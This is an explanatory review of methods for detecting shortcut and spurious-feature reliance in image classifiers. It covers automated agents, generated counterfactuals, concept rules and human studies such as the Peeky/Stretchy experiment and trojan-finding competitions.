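If a generated image of a wolf on grass scores 0.1 for "wolf" and one of a husky on snow scores 0.9, the loop rejects the hypothesis that the classifier detects wolves and keeps the hypothesis that it detects snow. The generator can produce such combinations even if no photograph in the original collection shows them. The loop needs only the classifier's scores, so it works for any type of network. However, it can test only hypotheses that the language model proposes and the generator can depict.

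### An agent tested on 130 constructed classifiers

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs this loop. An agent is a program in which a language model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chooses the next step. It receives a classifier and the name of the object the classifier should recognise. The agent can query the classifier, fetch the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, generate or edit pictures, and summarise what several pictures share.

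After the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for 20 new pictures of the object, ten with the attribute named in the conclusion and ten without it. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent receives the results and begins another round of experiments. The team calls this step self-reflection. In one example, the agent first concluded that a teddy bear classifier favoured educational settings. The new pictures scored highest when a child was interacting with the bear, so the agent narrowed its hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and the limit was ten.

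To test the agent, the team built 130 classifiers with known reliances, assembling each from two existing networks instead of training it. In a bird classifier that relies on beaches, for example, an object detector first looks for a bird. If it finds none, the classifier returns a low random score. If it finds one, a second network checks for a beach background. The classifier returns the detector's full score if there is a beach and a reduced score if there isn't. A setting called α controls the size of the reduction, with 0.9 for strong reliance and 0.5 for weaker reliance. Building in the reliance avoids the problem of networks that don't use a planted cue.

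The reliances fall into 18 categories: five for colours, two for materials, six for settings, four for the apparent age or gender of a person in the picture, and one for an object's state, such as an open umbrella. Half of the age and gender reliances follow common associations (for example, an apron classifier scores aprons higher on women), and the other half reverse them.

These classifiers are easier to describe than many trained networks because the team defined each thing they rely on with a short phrase, such as "a red bus". A trained network may rely on a texture that has no name. Even so, the phrase describes the constructed classifier only approximately, since the second network may respond to sand or open water as well as to beaches.

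### How well the descriptions scored

The main measure is a predictiveness score. For each description, the researchers generated ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, and counted how often the classifier agreed. A description unrelated to the classifier would be right about half the time. Li and colleagues compared their agent with three alternatives:

- a method modelled on an earlier system called MILAN, which describes the highest-scoring pictures and runs no experiments;
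- an agent modelled on another system, MAIA, which runs experiments but does not test its conclusion afterwards;
- ten independent agents of the second kind, from which the researchers took the description with the highest predictiveness score.

The team plots the scores as curves but does not give the numbers. The agent's average score rose over the rounds of self-reflection, whether reliance was strong or weaker. It came close to the score of the correct description and ended well above all three alternatives. The comparison with ten agents suggests that the gain did not come merely from having more attempts.

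For a second measure, GPT-4 read the correct description and two candidates, one from the agent and one from an alternative, and chose the candidate closer in meaning. When reliance was strong, it chose the agent's description in 59 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the alternative. This is a modest advantage, since 50 per cent would indicate no difference.

The paper does not report how many of the 130 classifiers had their planted attribute named by the agent, and neither measure gives that number. A description can predict scores well by naming something that merely accompanies the planted attribute. For example, if a classifier prefers wooden benches, "park benches" may predict its scores almost as well as "wooden benches". GPT-4's choices show which of two descriptions is closer to the truth, but both may be wrong.

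The test also can't measure how often the agent raises a false alarm, because every classifier in the benchmark has a planted reliance. The agent's instructions, which tell it to reveal biases, give as examples a preference for white dogs and one for surfboards on beaches. These examples involve colour and setting, which are also categories in the benchmark. The test would not penalize an agent that reported a bias in every classifier. Adding plain object detectors to the 130 classifiers would have made the false-alarm rate measurable.

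### Reliances that the agent missed

The team counted correct answers for ten further classifiers, each with two planted attributes. Five give a full score only if both attributes are present, for example a wooden bench on a beach. The other five give a full score if either is present.

| Classifier needs | Attributes found | Agent with self-reflection | Agent without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | Both | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
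| | One | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| | Neither | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Either attribute | Both | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | One | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| | Neither | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Self-reflection clearly helped when the classifier needed both attributes. If the agent has found only "wooden", some of the wooden benches it generates will not be on a beach and will score low, which shows that its explanation is incomplete.

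The results are much worse for classifiers that accept either of two attributes. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops once it has found one of them, but that can explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three it found neither. Each attribute probably also hides the effect of the other. A classifier that accepts benches that are either wooden or on a beach gives a full score to a wooden bench anywhere, and many benches are wooden, so "beach" looks like a poor hypothesis. For this classifier, the agent answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Tests that delete one part of a picture at a time fail in the same way.

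The team also applied the agent to two widely used networks. The agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. To check these findings, the researchers selected real photographs with and without each attribute. YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. CLIP's score for "teacher" differed much less, at 0.25 with a classroom background and 0.23 without one. The photographs may differ in other ways; for example, pedestrians away from crosswalks may be smaller or partly hidden. Removing the crosswalk from the same photograph would be a better test.

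### Searching with output probabilities alone

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the investigator sees only the classifier's output probabilities and doesn't know the class names. Its method looks for words whose pictures raise the probability of one chosen class.

The search starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws the picture, and the classifier returns the probability s of the class. The program computes two numbers from this:

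T = s − (moving average of earlier probabilities)

I = max(0, 0.01 − s)

T measures whether the latest change to the prompt helped, and I measures how far the probability still is from 1 per cent. If the moving average is 0.002 and the new picture scores 0.006, T is 0.004, which counts as an improvement, and I is also 0.004. The program converts both numbers into short instructions, such as to continue in the same direction with moderate changes. One language model turns the instructions into suggestions for the prompt, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words. The search ends when the classifier has assigned ten pictures in a row to the class, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes 15 seconds on the team's two graphics processors, so a search takes at most a little over four hours per class.

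The program also splits successful prompts into single words, generates a picture from each word alone, and keeps the five words whose pictures get the highest probabilities. This is useful for detecting shortcuts. If a picture generated from "wave" contains no snorkel but gets a high probability for "snorkel", a snorkel is not necessary for a high probability. But because each word is tested alone, this step may miss properties that matter only in combination. A prompt also counts as successful if the probability is at least 1 per cent. This is ten times the average across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the classifier may still give another class a higher probability.

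The team tested the method on 30 ImageNet classes and two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). It compared the five words with the correct class name. DEXTER needs only the network's weights, while CLIP-Dissect and WWW, two of the methods in the comparison, also need a collection of pictures.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.40 |
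| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The paper calls these figures both similarities and accuracies. Random words score 0.03, about what guessing among 30 classes would give, so the figures are probably the share of classes matched to the right name. UNBOX does well given how little it has to work with. It also came second on the ResNet-50 and first on the ViT when the team compared the words with captions of the training pictures.

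However, a high score is not evidence that the method finds the learned rule. If a network recognises the space bar class by scenes of people typing, a faithful description should mention typing and may match the class name poorly. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a low score may reflect a real bias in the network. A high score can mean that the network learned the intended target, or that the language model inferred the class name and added typical features.

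The paper's shortcut findings for ImageNet are examples rather than a test. According to the team, the ResNet-50 recognises snorkels by water, waves and marine animals, and daisies by the vegetation behind them. The ViT responds to straight lines for "horizontal bar" and to classrooms for "library". The evidence is generated pictures, heat maps and word lists. Half of the 30 classes came from an earlier study's list of classes with spurious features, but the paper does not report how many of those features appear in its word lists.

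Two further experiments used data with known shortcuts, Waterbirds and the CelebA collection of faces. A language model that can read images listed the features of generated pictures that the classifier confidently assigned to a class. The most frequent features included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used these words to find training pictures that conflict with the shortcut, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. On Waterbirds, the new classifier's accuracy for the worst group was 88.6 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent after ordinary training and 89.9 per cent after training with the correct group labels. On CelebA, it was 90.0 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent after ordinary training and 90.0 per cent with the correct labels.

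The words clearly helped repair a classifier, but they may not have come from the original classifier's behaviour. An image generator that draws a duck will often add water, so "water" could rank first even for a classifier that recognises only the bird. Running the method on a network trained on images where birds and backgrounds are not linked would show whether this happens.

The method also works less well for shortcuts that are hard to put into words. The search for howler monkeys converged poorly, which the team attributes to subtle textures and dense foliage in the training pictures. Changing the words of a prompt hardly affects such textures, so the probabilities do little to guide the search.

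### Choosing a rule from a list

FLUENT, the method in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, returns a logical rule instead of a free sentence. Experts supply a fixed list of rules, and FLUENT selects the one that best fits a picture. The list for the computer-generated pictures has six rules for three invented classes. One rule assigns a picture to "Kallow" if it contains an Alorn or a Vornex, also contains a Krad or a Zandool, and lacks four other patterns. The list for the bee photographs has three rules, one per class.

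The method uses the classifier's answer together with the outputs of separately trained concept detectors. It allows for the error rates of both by scoring each rule r as

w(r) = P(answer | class of r) × Σ Π P(detection | concept) P(concept)

The first factor is how often the classifier gives its current answer for pictures of the rule's class. The sum covers every combination of true concepts that satisfies the rule, and the product covers the concepts that the rule mentions.

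Take two of the bee rules. A bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs, while a hairy leg bee has both. Suppose the detectors report both traits and are right 90 per cent of the time, each trait is present in half of the pictures, and the classifier answers "bumble bee". The table shows the scores for two hypothetical classifiers that give this same answer:

| | Unreliable classifier | Reliable classifier |
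|---|---|---|
| Answers "bumble bee" for bumble bees | 40% | 98% |
| Answers "bumble bee" for hairy leg bees | 30% | 1% |
| Score of the bumble bee rule | 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.009 | 0.98 × 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.022 |
| Score of the hairy leg rule | 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.061 | 0.01 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.002 |
| Selected rule | Hairy leg bee | Bumble bee |

With the weak ResNet-50, the detectors affect the choice of rule more than the classifier's answer does, so FLUENT gives the rule for a different bee as its explanation of the answer "bumble bee". The rules could therefore imply the correct class more than twice as often as the classifier gave it. The selected rule contradicted the classifier's answer on 66.7 per cent of the generated pictures. The rule describes which concepts are probably in the picture, and the paper acknowledges that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision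 process.

The reported rule accuracy has to be read the same way. It measures how often FLUENT selects the rule that the picture's true concepts satisfy. A vision transformer trained with a method called DINO had the best result on the generated pictures, at 96.7 per cent. Seven of the 12 networks reached at least 90 per cent, and the other five ranged from 47.7 to 75.0 per cent.

Guessing among all six rules would be right 17 per cent of the time, but guessing between the two rules for the correct class would be right about half the time. One version of ConvNeXt V2 had a classifier accuracy of 94.7 per cent but a rule accuracy of only 54.0. Its concept detectors averaged 56.9 per cent, where guessing gives 50, so most of its correct rules probably came from information about the class. On the bee photographs, where selecting the right rule is the same as selecting the right class, the rules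 were less accurate than the classifier for all 12 networks.

Even perfect rule accuracy would not show which rule the classifier learned. Two classifiers could use the same network for their activations and give the same answers, although one relies on the listed concepts and the other on a shortcut in the background. FLUENT would receive the same answers, error rates and detections for both, so it would select the same rules. Rules inside a bottleneck model produce the class, but the classifier's output does not depend on the rule that FLUENT selects.

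### Editing a picture to change its class

A counterfactual image is a version of a picture with a small change that alters the classifier's answer. Such images can suggest hypotheses as well as test them. For example, if adding a collar to a picture of a cat changes the answer from "cat" to "dog", the effect of collars is worth investigating.

DiffEx, the method in Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), *Explaining in Diffusion*, automates the search. A language model looks at a few sample pictures and lists attributes at several levels of detail, such as facial hair, then beards, then particular styles of beard. An image editor applies an attribute s to N sample pictures, and the program computes

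f(s) = average of the classifier's score over the N edited pictures

The method begins with broad groups of attributes and keeps those with the highest scores. It then tries more specific attributes within these groups and keeps each one only if it scores higher than its parent. This avoids testing every attribute, but it can miss an attribute with a large effect if the broad group containing it has little effect on average.

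With this method, the team found that a collar made a classifier more likely to label an animal a dog, and suggested that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs. The team also found that changing lip colour or eye makeup alone had little effect on a classifier of apparent age, but changing both made a face score as much younger. These findings are hypotheses, because the main experiments include no planted cue to test the method against.

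The largest risk is that an edit changes more than the named attribute. Suppose a classifier computes the score for "dog" as 4 × muzzle length and ignores collars. An image editor trained on photographs in which most animals with collars were dogs may also lengthen the muzzle when it adds a collar. If it lengthens the muzzle by 0.3 units, the score rises by 1.2, and the investigator wrongly attributes the increase to the collar. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects could distort the scores. When they asked 50 people to rate how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, the average rating was 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces.

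An investigator can check for this by pasting the same collar onto the original photographs, which leaves the muzzle unchanged. The investigator can also show the edited pictures to a control classifier trained on photographs in which cats and dogs wore collars equally often. If its score for "dog" rises by a similar amount, the increase probably comes from a side effect of the edit.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a concept bottleneck into the image generator to control the edit. A user can switch a concept on or off, and a mask confines the changes to the relevant parts of the picture. The counterfactuals reflect a classifier inside the generator, so someone investigating a separate classifier would still have to test the pictures on it.

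A mask also can't separate an object's colour from its shape. The method is meant to preserve correlations between features, which makes pictures more realistic but can make it harder for an investigator to separate a shortcut from the target. A counterfactual image usually has to change the classifier's answer, look plausible and differ only slightly from the original. An edit that slightly alters both the collar and the muzzle can meet all three criteria.

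### When the language model expects the answer

Before it is given any scores, a language model can already associate surfboards with beaches, office workers with ties, and wolves with trees and snow. An explanation based on these associations will be right, and look like a discovery, if the classifier relies on the expected cue, but it can be fluent and wrong if the classifier has learned something else. The error may also be reassuring, because when the class name is sensible, the model may describe the intended target, for example by stating that the wolf classifier responds to a pointed snout and grey fur.

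Li and colleagues' benchmark tests for this influence by including classifiers with reversed associations. An agent that always reported the stereotype would be right about an apron classifier that favours women but wrong about one that favours men. The tested agent's descriptions predicted scores less well for the reversed classifiers, though they improved over the rounds. The agent's expectations therefore seem to have affected the results, but the experiments corrected some of the errors.

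The language model may not be the only source of the difference. When the researchers asked their image generator for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man. To study the effect of this, they used a tie classifier that relies on the presence of a man and replaced "a person" in the prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in fixed proportions. The agent found the reliance at every proportion, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. If every test picture contains a man, the scores cannot show that his presence matters.

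Carnemolla and colleagues withhold the class name, so the language model cannot suggest concepts by association with that name. But once the search produces a recognisable object, such as "snorkel", and adds it to the prompt, the model can add "water" by association. The study of sound classifiers combines several language models and keeps only the concepts on which their outputs agree, but this does not help if the models share the same association.

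A stronger control runs the whole system twice on the same class name, with scores from two classifiers that follow different rules. If it returns the same description both times, the description doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers can also give the language model only the class name and ask it to guess what the classifier relies on. Only successes beyond this baseline count as evidence that the experiments reveal the learned rule. Li and colleagues do not report such a baseline, although many of their planted associations would be easy to guess.

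Researchers can almost entirely rule out the influence of expectations by planting a cue that nobody would associate with the class, such as a coloured block in a corner, and including control classifiers without it. Casper's handwritten-digit puzzle would be a hard test of this kind, because a language model's prior knowledge would not suggest its rule.

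## What people find when they read the explanations

People who read an explanation have expectations too, and they have to interpret it before they can conclude anything about the task. Suppose a discovery method applied to the wolf classifier returns a row of pale patches from the bottom of photographs as the most important concept for "wolf". This explanation is faithful, because the classifier outputs "wolf" when there is snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. But the reader still has to decide what the patches have in common, and could settle on "snow", "paws" or "pale ground". These readings lead to different predictions. The classifier would probably label a husky on a pale beach a wolf, but only a reader who chose "pale ground" would expect that.

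The reader also has to recognise that something is wrong. Wolves often live in snowy places, so patches of snow can look like sensible context to someone who trusts the classifier. Measures of faithfulness such as SURF don't cover either step, because they compare an explanation with the classifier's output without involving a reader. Measuring how often people succeed requires an experiment with people, and the researchers knew what the classifier had learned in only a few such experiments.

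### Peeky and Stretchy

Sixt and colleagues ran one of the most careful of these experiments in 2022. Their image generator, Two4Two, draws two invented animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs stays extended, and the other moves inwards for a Peeky and outwards for a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions from 0 to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48 to 1. Where these ranges overlap, both animals are equally common, so a network can benefit from using other cues.

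The generator also controls the animal's colour, the background colour, the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres) and the animal's posture. Of these, the team linked only block shape and the animal's colour to the label. Clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly had round ones, but block shape gave no information about the ambiguous animals. Ambiguous Stretchies were more often red and ambiguous Peekies more often blue, and this link weakened as the leg position became clearer.

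To find out what the trained network relied on, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. Changing leg position flipped 41.7 per cent of predictions, far more than changing colour or block shape. Bending the animal flipped 3.6 per cent, almost as many as changing block shape, but in no consistent direction. A straight-line fit explained 93 per cent of the variation in the score changes for leg position, 75 per cent for colour, 31 per cent for block shape and less than 1 per cent for background or posture. The team therefore counted the first three as relevant, though block shape is borderline and calling it irrelevant would also be defensible.

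The main study had 240 participants, all with an academic degree. They watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Guessing would be right half of the time. The researchers assigned 80 people to each of three displays:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
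- The concept display showed five discovered concepts, each with example pictures in which the matching regions were highlighted. The team found them with an adapted version of ICE, the factorisation method.
- The counterfactual display showed rows of pictures in which one animal gradually changed as its class score rose or fell.

The counterfactuals came from a network that can also run backwards, from activations to a picture. Let z be a picture's activations and w the weights of the final step. The program adds a multiple of w to z and runs the network backwards to obtain a new picture, whose score is

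wᵀ(z + αw) + b = f(x) + αwᵀw

With weights (1, 2), wᵀw is 5, so α = 0.4 raises the score by 2. There is no separate image generator that could add its own associations.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 192 participants who remained after the team had excluded those whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding:

| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted pictures | Concepts | Counterfactuals |
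|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 45.8% | 100.0% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 32.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 32.2% | 90.3% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 18.6% | 79.0% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 32.2% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 32.2% | 84.5% |

Concepts did significantly worse than the sorted pictures. The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted pictures was not significant.

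### Why sorting the pictures worked better

People who guess should be right about half of the time, but those who saw concepts were right only about a third of the time. Of those who saw concepts, 81 per cent thought the background was relevant and 68 per cent thought posture was, compared with 46 per cent for leg position and 32 per cent for colour or block shape. They rated the irrelevant attributes above the relevant ones, so the display seems to have misled them.

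Their written answers suggest why. A highlighted region shows where a concept is, but an animal's legs, colour and block shape are all in the same place. One participant expected the display to mark only the legs and spine if leg position mattered, but it always marked at least the whole animal. Another reasoned that a marked animal could mean that colour, shape or rotation mattered. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), so the examples for a concept could include both animals, and the team did not present any concept as evidence for one of them. The sorted grid made it easy to compare the two animals, and many participants used the columns at either end to test their ideas.

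However, the grid did not help much with colour. In a preliminary study with the same kind of grid, 49 per cent of 43 participants identified colour as relevant, compared with 43 per cent in an earlier pilot reported in *Two4Two* (2021). Many people expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. When they saw blue animals of both kinds, they ruled out colour, although the network could still use it in doubtful cases. Most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias.

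The 93 per cent score for block shape probably overstates the grid's value. Clear Peekies mostly have cubic blocks, so cubes would appear at one end of the grid even if the network ignored block shape. Participants would then still say that the network used it, and they would be wrong. Sixt and colleagues showed participants only one network, so the study can't measure how often this happens. Colour is a fairer test because it is only weakly related to the label outside the ambiguous range.

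Counterfactuals helped people find the leg position and the colour bias, but made them worse at recognising that the background was irrelevant. As the score changed, the background colour shifted by about 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants noticed the background shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. The pictures correctly showed the result of moving the activations, but these 12 participants mistook a side effect for part of the rule.

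The result for concepts comes from one discovery method and one unusual type of network, so other concept displays might do better. The team excluded 21 of the 80 people who saw concepts but only 9 of those who saw the grid. This probably removed the people who were most confused by the concepts, so the exclusions probably did not make the concept display look worse than it was.

### Shortcuts that the reader does not suspect

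Sixt and colleagues gave their participants a list of attributes to consider. An investigator without such a list may never think of the shortcut, which makes the same explanation less likely to reveal it. Suppose a display is three times as likely to appear if the classifier relies on snow as if it does not. Someone who already saw a 50 per cent chance that the classifier relies on snow should raise that to 75 per cent, while someone who started at 1 per cent should raise it to only about 3 per cent and will probably not investigate further.

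Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to the pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check what a network had learned, they added the cue to new pictures that it had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it then moved more than 85 per cent of these pictures to the class linked to the cue, and as clean if the figure stayed below 10 per cent for every cue and class.

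They then defined three measures, each of which compares two sets of explanations:

| Measure | What it compares | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-shortcut detection | Explanations of a shortcut network for pictures with the cue, and an ideal explanation that marks only the cue | The method exposes the shortcut to someone who knows which pictures to use |
| Cause for concern | Explanations of a shortcut network and a clean network, both for pictures without the cue | Someone who doesn't know the cue has nothing to notice |
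| False alarm | Explanations of a clean network and a shortcut network, both for pictures with the cue | The method suggests a shortcut even when the network does not use it |

For attribution maps, the team measured how similar the maps look. For TCAV, it used a statistical test to compare how the concepts ranked.

When the list of concepts included the cue, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. When the list contained only legitimate concepts, such as clinical features of the bones, the rankings did not differ significantly between shortcut and clean networks for any of the three cues. An investigator who did not suspect the tag would therefore have seen nothing unusual. TCAV correctly indicated that the clean networks did not rely on the cues. The attribution maps were more prone to false alarms. For hand X-rays with a tag, even the clean networks' maps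 moderately resembled a map of the tag alone. This agrees with the later watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues.

The rankings may have differed even though the test found no significant difference, and a comparison based on a short list of concepts could miss a real change. In *Hide and Seek*, the importance of legitimate concepts fell, which suggests that a method can give some warning of an unknown shortcut without identifying it.

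Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess classifiers of dog breeds. They told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other group uninformed. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings:

| Explanation | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
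|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV results and had been warned about possible shortcuts clearly rejected the faulty classifier. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective without such a warning. But among people who saw TCAV results, the warning also lowered the median rating of the clean classifier from 4 to 3. The median ratings of the clean and faulty classifiers differed by one point with or without the warning, so it may have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

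A rating is also only indirect evidence that someone has found the shortcut. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Others may reject a classifier because they vaguely sense that something is wrong. When Im and colleagues asked people to describe how a mislabelled vehicle detector differed from a correct one, few of those shown real heat maps named the error.

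### Hidden associations in a large network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked people to identify the cue itself. They used a ResNet-50 that could recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes and also contained 12 planted associations. Four involved a small image pasted into the picture, such as a smiley that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four involved the style of the whole picture, such as an elephant-skin texture that made it answer "ice cream". The other four involved ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada".

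The nine methods in the comparison produce pictures that raise the score of a chosen class. Most of them generate new images, much as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did for the neurons of the digit network. For each association, participants saw ten such pictures and chose the cue from eight options. The study had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each method and 100 for all nine combined.

Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the page for a later competition based on this test, the record was 49 per cent. If everyone who failed to recognise the cue guessed at random, people recognised it in about 42 per cent of cases, since 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.125 ≈ 0.49. Without a list of options, the rate might well be lower. People were more successful and more consistent than CLIP, which the researchers tried as an automatic substitute.

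None of the methods helped people find the style associations, even though these changed the network's answer in 82 to 100 per cent of test pictures. People could discover the object associations, which changed the answer in only 31 to 43 per cent. How easily people find a cue therefore seems to depend less on how strongly the network responds to it than on whether it can be shown as a separate thing. Unlike a fork, which has an outline and a name, a texture spread over the whole picture has no location and may just look like an odd image. TCAV's failure to detect the blurred background also suggests this.

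Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report what happened when other researchers tried to beat the record. Yun and colleagues set a new one by improving an image generator from the original study. Contestants could also try to name four further associations, all with ordinary objects, whose cues the organisers had kept secret:

| Method | Cue for "lawn mower": spoon | Cue for "drum": carrot | Cue for "salmon": chair | Cue for "punching bag": potted plant |
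|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues' generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The first two entries named all four cues. This is strong evidence of recovery, because contestants had no list of options and nobody would expect a carrot to suggest a drum. Some of the wrong guesses look like associations a person would expect, since boxing gloves go with punching bags and a barrel is shaped like a drum.

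TextCAVs, which Nicolson entered, is the closest of these to the concept methods in the earlier sections. It applies TCAV's directional derivative to concept vectors that CLIP makes from words, then subtracts the value for an ordinary ImageNet network without the planted associations. Suppose the derivative of the "drum" score is 0.50 for "drumstick" and 0.30 for "carrot", and the ordinary network's values are 0.49 and 0.02. The subtraction leaves 0.01 for "drumstick" and 0.28 for "carrot", so "carrot" now ranks first. This works well if a clean version of the network exists. The makers of the wolf classifier had no such version, and any network they trained on the same photographs could learn the same shortcut.

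TextCAVs came third of four entries when crowd workers had to choose the cues for the 12 original associations. The workers saw only its top five words for each class, whereas a researcher can test further ideas. The 12 associations also included styles, so the two results are not directly comparable. The competition report concludes that people can now use several methods to find the pasted images and objects, but that the style associations are still hard to find.

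Everyone in these tests knew that there was a cue to find but not what it was, which puts them somewhere between Adebayo and colleagues' two groups. They had a good reason to keep looking and to take a strange answer seriously. Every question involved a planted cue, so the tests give no false-alarm rate. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted associations tend to be strong and may be much easier to find than the faults of ordinary networks.

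### Predicting the answer without naming the rule

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study in this group, with 465 participants. Its method starts with the activations just before the final weighted sum. It adds up their contributions to the class scores, largest first, until the network's predicted class is ahead of all others. For each activation selected this way, it looks for a region of the picture that, when blurred, pushes the activation past a threshold, and draws a box around that region.

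The researchers compared these boxes with concepts from ACE and CRAFT, with plain attribution maps and with no explanation. Each participant went through three rounds. In each they studied pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without explanations. The table shows the average accuracy over the three rounds:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
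|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

For huskies and wolves, VisionLogic users did significantly better than every other group, reaching 91 per cent in the last round. For otters and beavers, they did significantly better than the ACE and CRAFT groups, but not significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.16). For the foxes, there were no significant differences, and every group with explanations scored lower than the group without.

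This test does not measure task recovery, because nobody asked the participants what rule the network followed. As with written descriptions, people can predict a network's answers without knowing its rule, by using a cue that merely accompanies the real one.

The husky result is still some indirect evidence that people noticed the shortcut. *Sparks of Explainability* describes an earlier study with the same kind of test and 1,150 participants, in which the classifier was wrong about half of the husky and wolf pictures. Someone who just named the animal would have matched its answers only half the time. If Geng and colleagues kept this balance, people who reached 91 per cent had probably noticed the background or something closely related to it. The instructions to predict the AI's behaviour rather than the correct answer also gave them a useful hint.

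The husky scenario suits a method that draws boxes, because a box can separate an animal from its background but not the animal's colour from its shape. The boxes are also often large. In a separate check on 100 ImageNet photographs, the typical box for a ResNet-50 covered 46 per cent of the picture. The search found a suitable region for 90 per cent of the activations, but a similar search with randomly placed boxes of about the same size succeeded for 81 per cent. So a box's location is weaker evidence of what the network responds to than a reader might assume.

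Geng and colleagues showed the concepts from ACE and CRAFT as boxes too. This makes the comparison more even in one respect, but neither method was designed for that display, which may have made their concepts harder to read. Each group had 18 to 45 people, so a replication by a team that invented none of the methods would be valuable.

Participants in other recent studies made still easier judgements. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and used one or two words to describe the concepts they recognised. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people looked at the ten pictures that most activated a concept and judged how interpretable it was. These tasks can show whether people can name a concept, but even a clear concept may have no effect on the classifier's answer.

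*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to an investigation because its participants had to mark concepts that a classifier should not use. But the instructions explained shortcuts beforehand, using snow and wolves as the example. For one of the two models, the researchers had also added potentially spurious concepts to the list. The study therefore tests whether people can pick out an unsuitable concept once they know that some are present. It does not show whether they would have become suspicious without being told.

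### Would newer explanations do better?

The most obvious reply to the poor results of 2022 is that explanation methods have since improved. In Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, for example, a sparse autoencoder was much more faithful than ICE, the method on which Sixt and colleagues based their concepts. A better display might also help, since people in Sixt and colleagues' study found the colour bias far more often with counterfactual pictures than with highlighted regions.

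*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges Adebayo and colleagues' pessimism more directly. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and the paper proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. But even if a method produces measurably different explanations for two networks, a person may not be able to tell what the difference means. Most of the people who saw Sixt and colleagues' concepts drew the wrong conclusions from them, even though they had plenty of information.

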